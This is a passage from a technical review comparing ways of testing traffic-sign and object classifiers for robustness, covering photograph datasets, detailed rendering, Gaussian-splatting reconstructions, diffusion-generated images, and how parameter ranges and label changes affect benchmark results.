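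The results depend as much on how the images were edited as on the conditions the edits were meant to imitate. Compression errors reduced every classifier's accuracy by at least 30% at the mildest level, because they move parts of the sign out of place. Darkening reduced it by a few percent at most, even at the highest level, because the classifiers first rescale brightness, which largely undoes darkening of the whole picture. Real night photographs also contain headlight glare, sensor noise and motion blur, which rescaling doesn't remove. The classifiers were also simple, and the most advanced was a network with two convolutional layers.

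None of the 12 effects changes the viewpoint, and an edit could do so only in part. An edit computes the new image from the old pixels alone, but a camera in a new position records light that never reached the old one. Suppose the stop sign from the first section is 60 cm wide and 10 metres from the camera, and a wall stands 10 metres behind it. If the camera moves 20 degrees around the sign, software can narrow the sign from 60 to 56 pixels and get its outline almost right. But the point on the wall directly behind the centre of the sign now appears about 175 pixels to one side, nearly three sign widths away, and the old photograph doesn't show that point because the sign hid it.

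Editing a photograph also misplaces glare, which moves across a shiny sign as the camera moves but stays in the same place on the sign in an edited image. Enlarging a 15-pixel crop of a speed limit sign can't recover the digits that a camera would capture from closer up. When an edit changes the pose of a solid object such as a car, even the outline is wrong, because the original photograph doesn't show the far side. Zhao and colleagues cite this inability to imitate new shapes and poses as one reason for collecting photographs in OOD-CV.

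### Signs at night and signs from many countries

Newer photograph collections cover conditions that GTSRB lacks, especially night. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) introduced INTSD, which has 14,044 labelled signs from six districts of India. Most of the images come from videos shot with a cheap action camera, and the rest come from smartphones.

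On eight classes that INTSD shares with an older daytime set, three classifiers trained only on daytime signs reached 72%, 72% and 84% accuracy at night. After training on night images, they reached 96%, 97% and 93%. Adding an equal number of night images to the daytime set recovered most of the difference. In CURE-TSR, by contrast, a darkening filter barely reduced the accuracy of much simpler classifiers. The signs, countries and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. *YOLO-LLTS* (2025) presents a smaller set of real night images from China, on the grounds that daytime images converted to night cannot accurately measure performance at night.

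INTSD also shows why supporters of photographs distrust lists of parameters. Its largest class consists of 4,204 advertisements, which Mishra and Lone added because recognition systems confuse them with traffic signs. Another class holds signs that are broken, rusted, vandalised or covered with leaflets. A pack of clean meshes includes neither. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) goes further with new night videos from Indian roads, in which some signs have non-standard shapes, materials or lettering and others belong to categories outside the 41 training classes.

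*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-1M, the largest recent collection, assembled from existing datasets and internet sources around the world. It has 454 classes and about 1.27 million images, including edited copies that enlarged the collection by roughly 30%. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.6% of the test images, but only 87.7% of signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. CLIP, trained on images paired with text, is the best of the 19 networks tested, with 95.3% overall and 93.1% on the small signs.

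### Limits of photographs

In photographs, conditions such as viewing angle, size and blur change together. If a sign stands 3 metres to the side of a car's path, the camera sees it from an angle of about 4 degrees at a distance of 40 metres and about 17 degrees at 10 metres. At 10 metres the sign is also four times as wide in the image as it was at 40, and more likely to be blurred. If a classifier fails only in the last few frames, the photographs alone cannot show whether the angle or the blur caused the failures.

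The night results have the same problem. The daytime training images came from a different collection, so the camera and the roads changed along with the light. The same physical signs also appear in multiple INTSD images. Mishra and Lone say their split between training and test images is balanced by class, but they don't say whether they kept all images of one sign together. Part of the improvement after night training may therefore come from familiar cameras, roads or individual signs.

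A second problem is that photographs of rare conditions are hard to find, and photographs that combine them are even harder to find. OOD-CV has ten categories instead of twelve because the team could not find enough unusual bottles and televisions. Even the enlarged version has only 12 pictures of sofas in unusual weather, so a single mistake changes that score by more than 8 points. Yet combinations can lower accuracy much more than single changes do. In the first version, unusual context lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.5 points and unusual pose by 11.4, but both together lowered it by 24.5. Even in TS-1M, a large road-sign dataset, some classes have fewer than 40 test images, and ResNet-50's accuracy on those drops to 83.8%.

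Photograph collections omit some of the hardest images. Mishra and Lone sensibly discarded frames with too much glare or blur to make out any sign, because nobody could label them. The label of a rendered image is certain however bad the view, but it would be unfair to count a model's errors on unreadable signs as failures.

Labelling takes a lot of work. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2020), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, measured an average of 2.4 minutes to mark all the signs in a street image and 19.6 seconds to classify each one. For the 52,608 images and 266,238 signs that their annotators worked on, that is about 3,500 hours. The resulting labels record positions and classes but not camera angles or light directions. Labels in OOD-CV, which include the object's 3D pose, took about 15 minutes per image. At that rate, labelling the GTSRB test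 set alone would take more than 3,000 hours.

A collection of photographs also can't be searched for a worst case as a rendered scene can. If a classifier is unsure about a sign at 18 degrees, the tester can't generate a photograph of the same sign at 19. The nearest substitute is a video test that Taori and colleagues use. They take one frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that look much the same to a person, and count the classifier as correct only if it gets all of them right. This measures worst-case accuracy over whatever frames the camera happened to record. GTSRB could be scored similarly by requiring a correct answer on all 30 images of a sign. The best result of 2011 left about 68 wrong answers among 12,630 test images. Even if each were on a different sign, only about 68 of the 421 signs would fail, and the score would be about 84%.

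GTSRB leaves little room for improvement under its usual scoring. Removing half of those 68 errors would raise accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, and a few badly lit signs could decide the ranking. The benchmark is harder when the training data come from other countries. After Zhao and colleagues removed GTSRB and all other German images from the TS-1M training data, their 19 networks scored between 90.1% and 95.0% on GTSRB. But 16 of them were within one percentage point of each other, so the German signs still barely separated them. When Polish images were held out in the same way, scores on Polish signs ranged from 84.6% to 97.2%.

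## The case for more realistic rendered, reconstructed and generated images

Photographs show real dirt and weather, but a tester cannot move the sun in them. Simple rendered scenes allow this, but the sign is always clean and there is no street around it. Some researchers therefore want images that look like photographs but have settings a tester can change. They render signs in much more detail, reconstruct real places from photographs, or generate images with a neural network. All three methods take part of the image from photographs, and the tester loses some control over that part.

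### Detailed rendering of German signs

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset (Signset for short) of 105,500 rendered scenes, with 500 for each of 211 classes of German traffic sign. Sielemann and colleagues first presented the dataset at a transport conference in 2024.

Every sign starts as a clean drawing from Wikipedia's overview of German signs. Software fades the colours by amounts based on a sample of real signs, then adds grey patches for dirt and scratches and grey rectangles for old stickers. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones, turns this drawing into a realistic worn surface. It was trained on more than 200 worn signs, which the city of Karlsruhe helped to collect. The GAN works on small pieces of a sign at a fixed scale,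 so it can also age signs of other shapes and sizes, including new designs that rarely appear in photographs. However, it treats all types of sign alike, so it does not reproduce damage typical of one type, such as particular dirt on animal-crossing signs.

The pipeline then puts the sign on a pole. About half of the vertical poles carry additional signs, in combinations that German traffic rules permit. The light and the surroundings come from 327 environment maps. An environment map is a photograph that covers every direction from one point. The renderer treats each part of it as a light source, so a map of a sunset lights the sign orange from one side. Three quarters of the scenes also contain a randomly placed 3D tree, which shades the sign if it stands between the sign and the sun.

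Finally, software imitates the camera by adding errors in exposure and colour balance, the slight blur of a particular 35-millimetre lens, lens flare, noise, up to 10 pixels of motion blur, colour fringes, sharpening and traces of the sensor's colour filter. Signset therefore includes many of the effects that the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark leaves out, but it has no simulated rain, snow or fog, and its signs are not retroreflective.

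Sielemann and colleagues rendered every scene twice, once with Cycles and once with OGRE. Cycles is a path tracer, which follows rays of light as they bounce around the scene. OGRE is a rasteriser, which calculates the colour of each visible surface more directly and takes less time. The dataset lists the randomly chosen settings for each image, such as the environment map and the amount of blur.

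A tester has less control over these scenes than over the plain ones in the 2023 benchmark. Turning an environment map can move the sun from the right to the left, but raising the sun by ten degrees requires a different map, which also changes the clouds, the colour of the light and the background. The tester can choose where the grey patches of wear go, but the GAN determines what they look like. The renderers, Cycles and OGRE, also aren't differentiable, so a search for failures has to work without gradients. The public Signset dataset contains only finished images. Most users don't have the pipeline, so they can sort the images by their settings but can't move the camera.

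### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To measure how realistic their images are, Sielemann and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-Small network on each of several datasets and tested every network on all of them. They used the 43 classes that Signset shares with GTSRB. For comparison, they included CATERED, an older set of synthetic signs from the CARLA driving simulator.

| Training images | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on Signset, path-traced | Tested on Signset, rasterised | Tested on CATERED |
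|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signset, path-traced | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Signset, rasterised | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 86.1% |

A network trained only on rendered signs classified 98.3% of real signs correctly, 1.6 percentage points below the network trained on GTSRB itself. This is a strong result for synthetic training images, although it means about 17 errors per thousand signs instead of one.

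The path-traced and rasterised versions of Signset are almost equally good as training images, so simulating how light bounces around the scene seems to add very little here. This is plausible, because a traffic sign is a flat plate that gets most of its light directly from the sun and sky, and small crops hide subtle effects. The result is encouraging for people who prefer rendering that takes less compute, but it doesn't show that the plain scenes of the 2023 benchmark would do as well. Both versions of Signset have the same worn surfaces, environment maps and camera effects, and any of these could explain why the images are useful.

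The choice of renderer matters more when the images are used for testing. The network trained on GTSRB misclassified 10.6% of the path-traced images and 12.6% of the rasterised ones. Both versions show the same scenes, so switching from path tracing to rasterisation alone increased the number of errors by almost a fifth.

The gap between Signset and CATERED is much larger. Sielemann and colleagues think Signset probably does better because of the GAN's worn surfaces, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. They designed Signset's 43 shared classes as a synthetic twin of GTSRB, with similar camera settings, which would help on GTSRB whatever the signs looked like. CATERED's crops are also tighter, and its scenes come from different software. A network trained on CATERED gets only 86.1% on CATERED's own test images, hardly more than a network trained on Signset does. A lack of realism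 doesn't explain errors when the training and test images come from the same simulator, so CATERED is probably difficult or inconsistent in some other way. Sielemann and colleagues don't report a direct test of the worn surfaces, which would involve rendering Signset again with clean signs and changing nothing else.

Networks trained on Signset do well on GTSRB, but the network trained on GTSRB drops to 89.4% or less on Signset. Sielemann and colleagues see this as evidence that Signset is a demanding test. It may be, because it includes night scenes and GTSRB comes from daytime video, but errors in the rendering could also lower the score. The recorded settings could help separate these causes. GTSRB's lack of night scenes is a likely explanation if the errors are mostly in dark images, but the rendering is more suspect if they are just as common in ordinary daylight.

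### A test with motion blur

Sielemann and colleagues also show how the pipeline can measure robustness to a single effect. They trained ResNet-18, a small network, on GTSRB and tested it on rasterised signs with no motion blur, medium blur and strong blur. For each set, they used a series of statistical tests to find the level of robustness they could certify with a chosen confidence. The level was 0.90 without blur, 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. These levels are not plain accuracies, though they also depend on how often the network gives the correct label. The researchers also estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's answers. The share that came from the sign rather than its surroundings fell from 0.74 without blur to 0.58 with strong blur.

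The experiment makes little use of the 3D scene. The pipeline adds motion blur to the finished image with a 2D filter, which a tester could also apply to a photograph. With a rendered image, the tester does know how much blur was there beforehand, whereas a photograph from a moving car already contains some. But Sielemann and colleagues leave for later work the changes for which a 3D scene is most useful, such as camera angle and shadows.

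They also warn that test images have to meet a higher standard than training images. Training images only need to cover real conditions well enough for the network to learn to handle them, while errors on test images must also indicate how often the network will fail on real signs. If the rendered tree shadows were twice as dark as real ones, a network trained on them would probably still learn to recognise signs in real shade, but testing it on them would produce failures that do not happen on the road. The score of 98.3% on GTSRB is therefore good evidence that Signset works as training data, but much weaker evidence that it works as a test.

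### Reconstructing real places

However detailed it is, a rendered scene shows an invented place. A reconstruction starts from photographs of a real one. A widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, a colour and an opacity. Software first works out where the camera was for each photograph, then adjusts the blobs until they reproduce all the photographs closely. After that, it can draw the scene from positions where no camera ever was. For each pixel it sorts the blobs from front to back and blends their colours:

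$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the colour of blob *i* and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light from blob *i* that gets through the blobs in front of it. If a red blob from the stop sign, with colour (190, 20, 30) and opacity 0.8, is in front of an opaque grey wall with colour (120, 120, 120), the pixel is 80% red and 20% grey, which gives (176, 40, 48).

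Unlike an edited photograph, a reconstruction can show what was behind a sign if one of the other photographs showed it. The method also uses a differentiable renderer, so in principle a tester could use gradients to search for camera positions that cause perception errors.

The tester mainly loses control over the light. The blobs store the colours that surfaces had when photographed, including the shadows. The tester can easily move the camera, but can't move the sun without adding a separate model of the lighting.

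### Mapping success and failure in a reconstruction

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, use Gaussian splatting to study adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that can make a network give a wrong answer when someone sticks them on an object. Earlier tests often reported whether a patch worked from one view. Yuan and Zhang keep the patch fixed and map the views from which it works. If θ describes the position and settings of the camera, and *S*(θ) is 1 when the patch succeeds and 0 when it doesn't, the result is the set

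$$E = \{\theta : S(\theta) = 1\}$$

They call this set the operational envelope. The same idea works for a clean sign. If *S*(θ) is 1 whenever the network makes a mistake, the set contains the views that cause ordinary failures.

In each large-scale test scene, Yuan and Zhang vary nine settings, including the camera's direction, its angle around the object, its distance and its zoom. Each setting takes 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each, for 2,457 views per scene. They change one setting at a time, so these sweeps can't reveal failures that occur only when two settings change together, such as a steep angle and a long distance.

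To check the reconstructions, Yuan and Zhang photographed seven scenes with one main object each. Three were traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and four were office items such as a laptop and a binder. They reconstructed each scene without a patch and added the patch digitally. Then they attached a printed copy to the real object and took more photographs, an average of about 305 per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. They also tried a simpler method, which warps a flat picture of the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto a render of the clean scene. The table shows how often the patch fooled the network.

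| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
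| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement with the photographs for AdvScene and 93.54% for flat warping. These figures are 100% minus the difference between the overall success rates in the last row, so they do not measure how often a photograph and its matching render give the same result. If a patch worked in the first 50 of 100 photographs and in the last 50 of the matching renders, the agreement would be 100% even though every pair disagreed.

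The separate rows show that AdvScene is far better than flat warping at close range and steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked but flat warping predicted success in about 60% of views. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene greatly overestimates the patch's success, and flat warping is closer to the photographs. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. Their later analysis therefore focuses on near and medium distances. This is a serious limit for traffic signs, which drivers usually need to recognise from much further away than 3 metres.

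Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 28 street scenes with traffic signs, recorded by the driverless taxi company Waymo. They tested two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, and measured how much more often each one missed the sign when it carried a patch. The results depended on which way the camera moved from the starting view. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so only one direction of movement turns the sign further from view or pushes it towards the edge of the image. The two detectors also had different weak regions. Yuan and Zhang had no matching photographs of patched signs in these streets, so the evidence that the maps are accurate comes from the seven scenes they photographed themselves.

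### From patches to ordinary scene changes

The method is also well suited to testing robustness without patches. A tester could reconstruct a junction, leave its signs clean and map the camera positions from which a detector misses one. Yuan and Zhang already measure part of this, because they calculate a patch's effect by subtracting the detector's failure rate on the clean sign in the same views. The results would probably be lopsided without patches too, since the lopsidedness comes from the layout of roads rather than from the patch. A benchmark that treats left and right camera movements as equally likely may therefore represent driving poorly.

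The 99.30% figure measures how well renders reproduce the effect of a patch on one classifier, so it is little evidence of how well they would reproduce mistakes on clean signs. Patches are arguably harder to reproduce, because a blurry reconstruction would destroy the fine patterns they depend on, but ordinary failures may have other causes, such as glare or motion blur. Yuan and Zhang do not vary light, shadows, weather or motion blur, so their results cannot show whether a reconstruction would reproduce failures caused by these conditions.

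### Generated images and ImageNet-D

A diffusion model can produce a photo-like image from a short description. It starts with random noise and removes a little of it in each of many steps, guided by the text. It learned to do this from a huge collection of captioned images. The method needs no mesh or environment map, and it can produce an image of a mailbox in a sandstorm without anyone having to find one.

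In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. From a large pool of images, they kept only those that four chosen networks all misclassified. People then removed faulty images, which left 4,835. ResNet-101, which was not among the four networks, scored 67.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 12.6% on these images.

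This drop does not measure how much an unusual background or material hurts a network, because selection can make a test hard whether or not its images are generated. Before selection, a large version of CLIP classified roughly 94% to 96% of the images in the pool correctly. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs by the same rule, a smaller version of CLIP, not among the four, scored 11.1% on those photographs and 21.9% on the generated images.

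The changes in ImageNet-D also don't vary by degree. For example, a bench is either in a swimming pool or not, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much change a network tolerates.

### Snow on a slider

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made such changes continuous. Let *w* be the internal numbers of Stable Diffusion. For each kind of object and each condition, they trained a small set of adjustments, Δ*w*, that moves the output from "a mailbox" towards "a mailbox in heavy snow", for example. A slider, *s*, sets how much of the adjustment to apply:

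$$w(s) = w + s\,\Delta w$$

At a setting of 0, the model produces an ordinary image. At 2.5, the highest setting in the main benchmark, the change is usually obvious. Every version of an image starts from the same noise, and the adjustment is off for the first quarter of the steps, when the model lays out the picture. The mailbox therefore keeps much the same position and shape as the snow increases.

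Dünkel and colleagues trained 1,400 separate adjustments, one for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 conditions. Six of the conditions are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms, and the other eight are styles such as cartoons and paintings. The training took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. They then generated 420,000 images at six slider settings from 0 to 2.5.

Strong settings can alter an image so much that it no longer shows the intended object, so a classifier's answer may be right even when it is marked wrong. Dünkel and colleagues remove such images with four automatic checks. Two compare the image with a description of the object, and two compare it with the version at setting 0. The filter rejects any image that fails at least two checks. On images that people had labelled, it caught 88% of those that no longer showed the right object and wrongly rejected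 12% of the good ones. An older filter based only on text descriptions caught 90% but wrongly rejected 36%. It removed many difficult but valid images, which made classifiers look more robust than they were.

The final benchmark contains 192,168 images. In a random sample of 300, people found three that didn't show the right object. This 1% error rate is low, but the filter was developed with labelled images from only two conditions, snow and cartoons, so its accuracy for the other 12 is less certain.

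### Results from CNS-Bench

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the slider setting. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other networks at low settings and worse at high ones, which an average over all settings would not show.

They also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest setting at which a classifier gets it wrong:

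$$s^{*} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

where *X*(*s*) is the image at setting *s* and *c* is the correct class. With snow, failures increased gradually. With cartoons, many occurred at around 1.5, possibly because classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class.

Dünkel and colleagues gave each network an overall score by dividing its loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, an early image network. Among five networks of similar size, VMamba lost the least accuracy, with a score of 0.57, followed by DeiT3 at 0.61, ConvNeXt at 0.69, ResNet-152 at 0.79 and the standard ViT at 0.93. But ConvNeXt ranked above DeiT3 after a correction for ordinary accuracy, similar in purpose to the one by Taori and colleagues, so the order of these two depends on the scoring method as well as the images.

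A comparison with real weather photographs was less reassuring. Dünkel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the training photographs from OOD-CV and tested it on generated images of the same kinds of objects in snow, rain and fog. Accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a slider setting of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. On OOD-CV's real weather photographs it was 68.4%, lower than at any slider setting they tried. They think many of the photographs are hard for other reasons, such as poor image quality or partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too mild, or the generated objects too easy to recognise, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

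### Why "more snow" is not a physical unit

A renderer can simulate fog with a set density per metre. At a density of 0.03 per metre, a sign 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast (*e* to the power of −1.5). If a classifier fails at that density, an engineer can relate the density to the visibility that weather stations report and estimate how often the failure will occur on a given road.

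A slider setting has no such meaning. Snow at 2.0 doesn't correspond to any number of millimetres per hour or centimetres on the ground. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adjustment for each class, so 2.0 may mean light snow for one object and a blizzard for another. More isn't even always more. When they raised the slider by 0.5 and measured the change with CLIP, the image matched the intended condition better in only 73% of cases. People's judgements of visibility also show how loosely the setting relates to the picture:

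| Slider setting | Images in which people clearly saw the change | Average accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 72% |

At a slider setting of 1.0, most images don't clearly show the condition, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of robustness to it. The slider can also change more than the intended condition. A diffusion model learns what snow looks like from captioned images, and if snowy images also tend to have grey skies or bare trees, turning up the snow may add those too. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended condition.

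The slider is still useful for comparing classifiers, because all of them see the same images, but it can't be used to set a safety limit. Knowing that a classifier is "reliable in snow up to 1.5" wouldn't help someone decide whether a car may drive in a snowstorm.

CNS-Bench has two further problems when applied to traffic signs. It deliberately keeps the layout of each image, so it doesn't test changes in camera angle. Its classes are also mostly things such as animals, vehicles and tools, which remain recognisable when small details change. On a speed limit sign, a few altered pixels can turn a 50 into a 60. A filter that checks only whether the image still looks like a speed limit sign would keep the altered image with its old label of 50, and the benchmark would count the correct answer, 60, as an error.

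## Which scene changes to test: parameter ranges, labels and test scenes

Camera azimuth of 24 degrees has a physical meaning, unlike a snow slider set to 2.0. But benchmark designers still have to choose how much azimuth to allow, and the same classifier can look fragile or nearly perfect depending on whether they choose 5, 24 or 50 degrees.

### Where ranges come from

In the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark, a search may change each scene parameter by up to 20% of its range, or 24 degrees of azimuth, 12 of elevation and 16 of tilt. Venkatesh and colleagues write that they limited the camera angles to match real driving. This is hard to accept for tilt, which makes the sign lean in the image and starts anywhere from −40 to 40 degrees. A car on an ordinary road never leans 40 degrees, although a sign on a damaged post might.

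In Synset Signset Germany, Sielemann and colleagues drew the same angle, which they call roll, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so about 95% of their images are within 4 degrees of upright. Venkatesh and colleagues do not say whether the 2023 settings are spread evenly over their range. If they are, only 10% are within 4 degrees of upright. The two datasets are closer on the sideways angle. Its standard deviation is 21 degrees for signs on upright poles in Signset, and would be about 35 degrees for the 2023 settings if they are spread evenly from −60 to 60. Sielemann and colleagues cite no measurements for their distributions either.

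A hypothetical classifier shows how much the choice of tilt range matters. It labels every sign correctly at tilts of up to 20 degrees in either direction and fails at larger tilts.

| Starting tilts | Largest allowed change | Average-case accuracy, starting settings | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, −40° to 40° | 16° | 50% | 10% |
| Even spread, −40° to 40° | 4° | 50% | 40% |
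| Normal, standard deviation 2° | 16° | 100% | 95% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2° | 4° | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, a test scene is kept only if it starts within 4 degrees of upright, because a 16-degree change would take any other scene past 20 degrees.

The distance range, by contrast, is too narrow. It runs from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, so the sign looks at most 1.5 times as large in one image as in another. When a car approaches a real sign from 40 metres to 10, the sign's apparent size quadruples. From the middle of the range, the largest allowed change alters the apparent size by only about 8%.

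The formulas in the paper also limit how much a search can change a parameter, but not the parameter's final value. A scene that starts at an azimuth of 60 degrees could move to 84, where a sign that is 60 pixels wide from the front is only 6 pixels wide. The program presumably stops some parameters at the ends of their ranges, since a colour saturation above 1 has no meaning, but the paper does not specify which.

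Measured camera paths would give better ranges. Suppose a sign stands 3 metres to the side of a car's path on a straight road and faces the traffic. The car's camera sees 28 degrees to each side, like the 56-degree lens that *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) simulated to study car detection. As the car approaches, the viewing angle (azimuth) grows until the sign leaves the image at 28 degrees, when the car is still 5.6 metres away, so azimuths of 40 or 60 degrees never occur for this sign. Bends, junctions and badly mounted signs produce larger angles, but only measurements can show how often.

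A team could take these measurements from ordinary driving recordings:

1. Work out the camera's position relative to each sign in every frame, from a map or from the video itself.
2. Keep the frames in which the car still has to read the sign.
3. Draw starting settings from the recorded combinations of distance and angle, because the two change together.
4. Set the allowed change from the differences between several cars passing the same sign.

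Liu and colleagues did something similar for the contents of their simulated streets, where they placed vehicles and pedestrians according to traffic statistics.

Wide ranges are reasonable for finding out what a network is sensitive to. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) rotate the camera through a full circle and state that their dataset is not intended to measure robustness in deployment. Venkatesh and colleagues could similarly defend their tilt range as a hard test for comparing search methods, but they would have to drop the claim that it matches real conditions.

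### Which parameters do the most damage

A benchmark with a limited budget should concentrate on the changes that cause failures. The best-known comparison of such changes is now mainly of historical interest because the networks it tested are old. In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered about 7 million images of 54 kinds of object, with 50 objects of each kind. They varied five factors and gave each a standard value, such as an upright pose. They trained 11 existing networks on objects at the standard values, then tested them on new objects with one factor changed at a time.

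The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points. The researchers adjusted the whole network during training (fine-tuning) for the results in the first column, and only a new final layer for those in the second.

| Factor changed | Whole network trained | Final layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pose of the object | 50 | 42 |
| Background | 22 | 26 |
| Size | 20 | 23 |
| Position in the image | 6 | 6 |
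| Colour of the light | 3 | 2 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that networks cope with changes in position and light colour because ordinary editing of training images can imitate both. Such editing can't turn an object around, which fits the later finding from photographs that it barely helps with unusual poses.

*MAPS* covers more kinds of object, with 2,618 meshes in 560 ImageNet classes, and varies nine parameters for the camera, light and background. Galella and colleagues rendered meshes from 100 of the classes, each under 5,000 random settings, and tested 20 networks on the images. They used regression to estimate how each parameter affects a network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Greater camera distance reduced the margin most. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest influences for every network, whatever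 its ordinary accuracy. The direction and strength of the light mattered less.

These rankings depend on the ranges too. Galella and colleagues rescaled each parameter by its spread before the regression, so a parameter with a wider range tends to look more important. Distance, for example, varied by a factor of eight. They also searched for settings at which three reference networks could recognise each mesh, but for five meshes, mostly long objects such as a bullet train, they found none that worked for any of the networks. When they moved the camera closer than their usual minimum, one of the networks recognised all five.

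Even so, both studies suggest that the 2023 benchmark mostly tests the wrong scene changes. It barely varies distance and has no background, while nine parameters in its larger version control colour, brightness and shininess. Colour may matter more for signs than for furniture or animals, but neither study tests this. The benchmark also leaves out the camera's electronics. Liu and colleagues found that pixel size affected how well a car detector worked on images from another simulated camera. The step that reconstructs full colour from the sensor's readings also affected this when the camera recorded only 8 bits per pixel.

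### When a change alters the label

A robustness test assumes that the correct answer stays the same. For a traffic sign, strong coloured light can break this assumption. A renderer multiplies the red, green and blue values of the surface by those of the light, and the 2023 benchmark allows light from yellow through green to cyan, at any saturation. This is what fully saturated light does to four typical sign colours:

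| Surface | White light | Yellow light | Green light | Cyan light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (190, 20, 30) | (190, 20, 0) | (0, 20, 0) | (0, 20, 30) |
| White | (240, 240, 240) | (240, 240, 0) | (0, 240, 0) | (0, 240, 240) |
| Yellow | (250, 200, 0) | (250, 200, 0) | (0, 200, 0) | (0, 200, 0) |
| Orange | (240, 120, 0) | (240, 120, 0) | (0, 120, 0) | (0, 120, 0) |

A stop sign in green light is nearly black with green letters, but its shape and wording still identify it. Other signs depend on colour. In the United States, a yellow diamond is a permanent warning, and an orange diamond with the same symbol is a temporary one at roadworks. In green light they differ only in brightness. If the light on the yellow sign is 40% weaker, its face becomes (0, 120, 0), the same colour as the orange sign in full light. If a benchmark contained both signs, neither a classifier nor a person could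 tell these two images apart, because the scene has no road or sky from which to judge the colour of the light.

Milder colours don't cause this problem. If Venkatesh and colleagues drew the saturation of the ambient and diffuse light uniformly and independently, both exceed 0.8 in only 4% of starting settings. But a search may raise each saturation by 0.2, so it can reach such strong colours from 16% of starting settings. The benchmark's starting hues range from 60 to 180 degrees, which excludes the orange light of a low sun, at about 30 degrees.

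Tilt can also change a label. In Germany, a white arrow pointing right on a blue disc means "turn right here", and a similar arrow pointing diagonally down to the right means "pass on the right". Because the disc is round, tilting the first sign by 45 degrees almost produces the second. A tilt of 2 degrees is too small to cause this confusion.

At extreme viewing angles, the sign disappears. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes uncommon views from accidental ones, which hide an object's structure, such as a painting seen from the side. Uncommon views are fair tests because a person can still name the object, but accidental views are not. A sign that has shrunk to 6 pixels across is close to an accidental view.

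Researchers often use networks to remove invalid images. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) discarded any 3D object that a classifier recognised in fewer than 10% of its views. This takes little effort, but it also discards objects that are clear to people and hard for the network, which are the ones a robustness test needs. Galella and colleagues inspected every mesh by eye and confirmed that at least one of three networks could recognise it in some setting. This shows that the mesh is a good model of the object, but gives little evidence about images rendered at the extreme settings.

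Having people classify images at the extremes of each parameter's range would be better, and it is practical. With 15 varying parameters and 56 signs, setting one parameter at a time to each end of its range gives 1,680 images. Ertler and colleagues found that a person takes 19.6 seconds to classify a sign, so one person would need about nine hours. The team should also include a sample of the failures found by its search, because those combine several changes. Each person would see the images at the resolution the classifier receives and choose from the full list of classes. If most people misclassify an image, the team should narrow the range or drop the image.

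### Seventeen parameters, of which fifteen vary

Venkatesh and colleagues hold two of the 17 parameters constant in the larger version of the 2023 benchmark, so a search can change only 15.

This hardly matters for whether a full grid is practical, since five values per parameter would still require about 31 billion images per sign, far too many to render. It matters more for the paper's explanation of its results. With the same search, an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 0.46 in the smaller version and 0.20 in the larger one. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the drop to the added degrees of freedom, which make failures easier to find.

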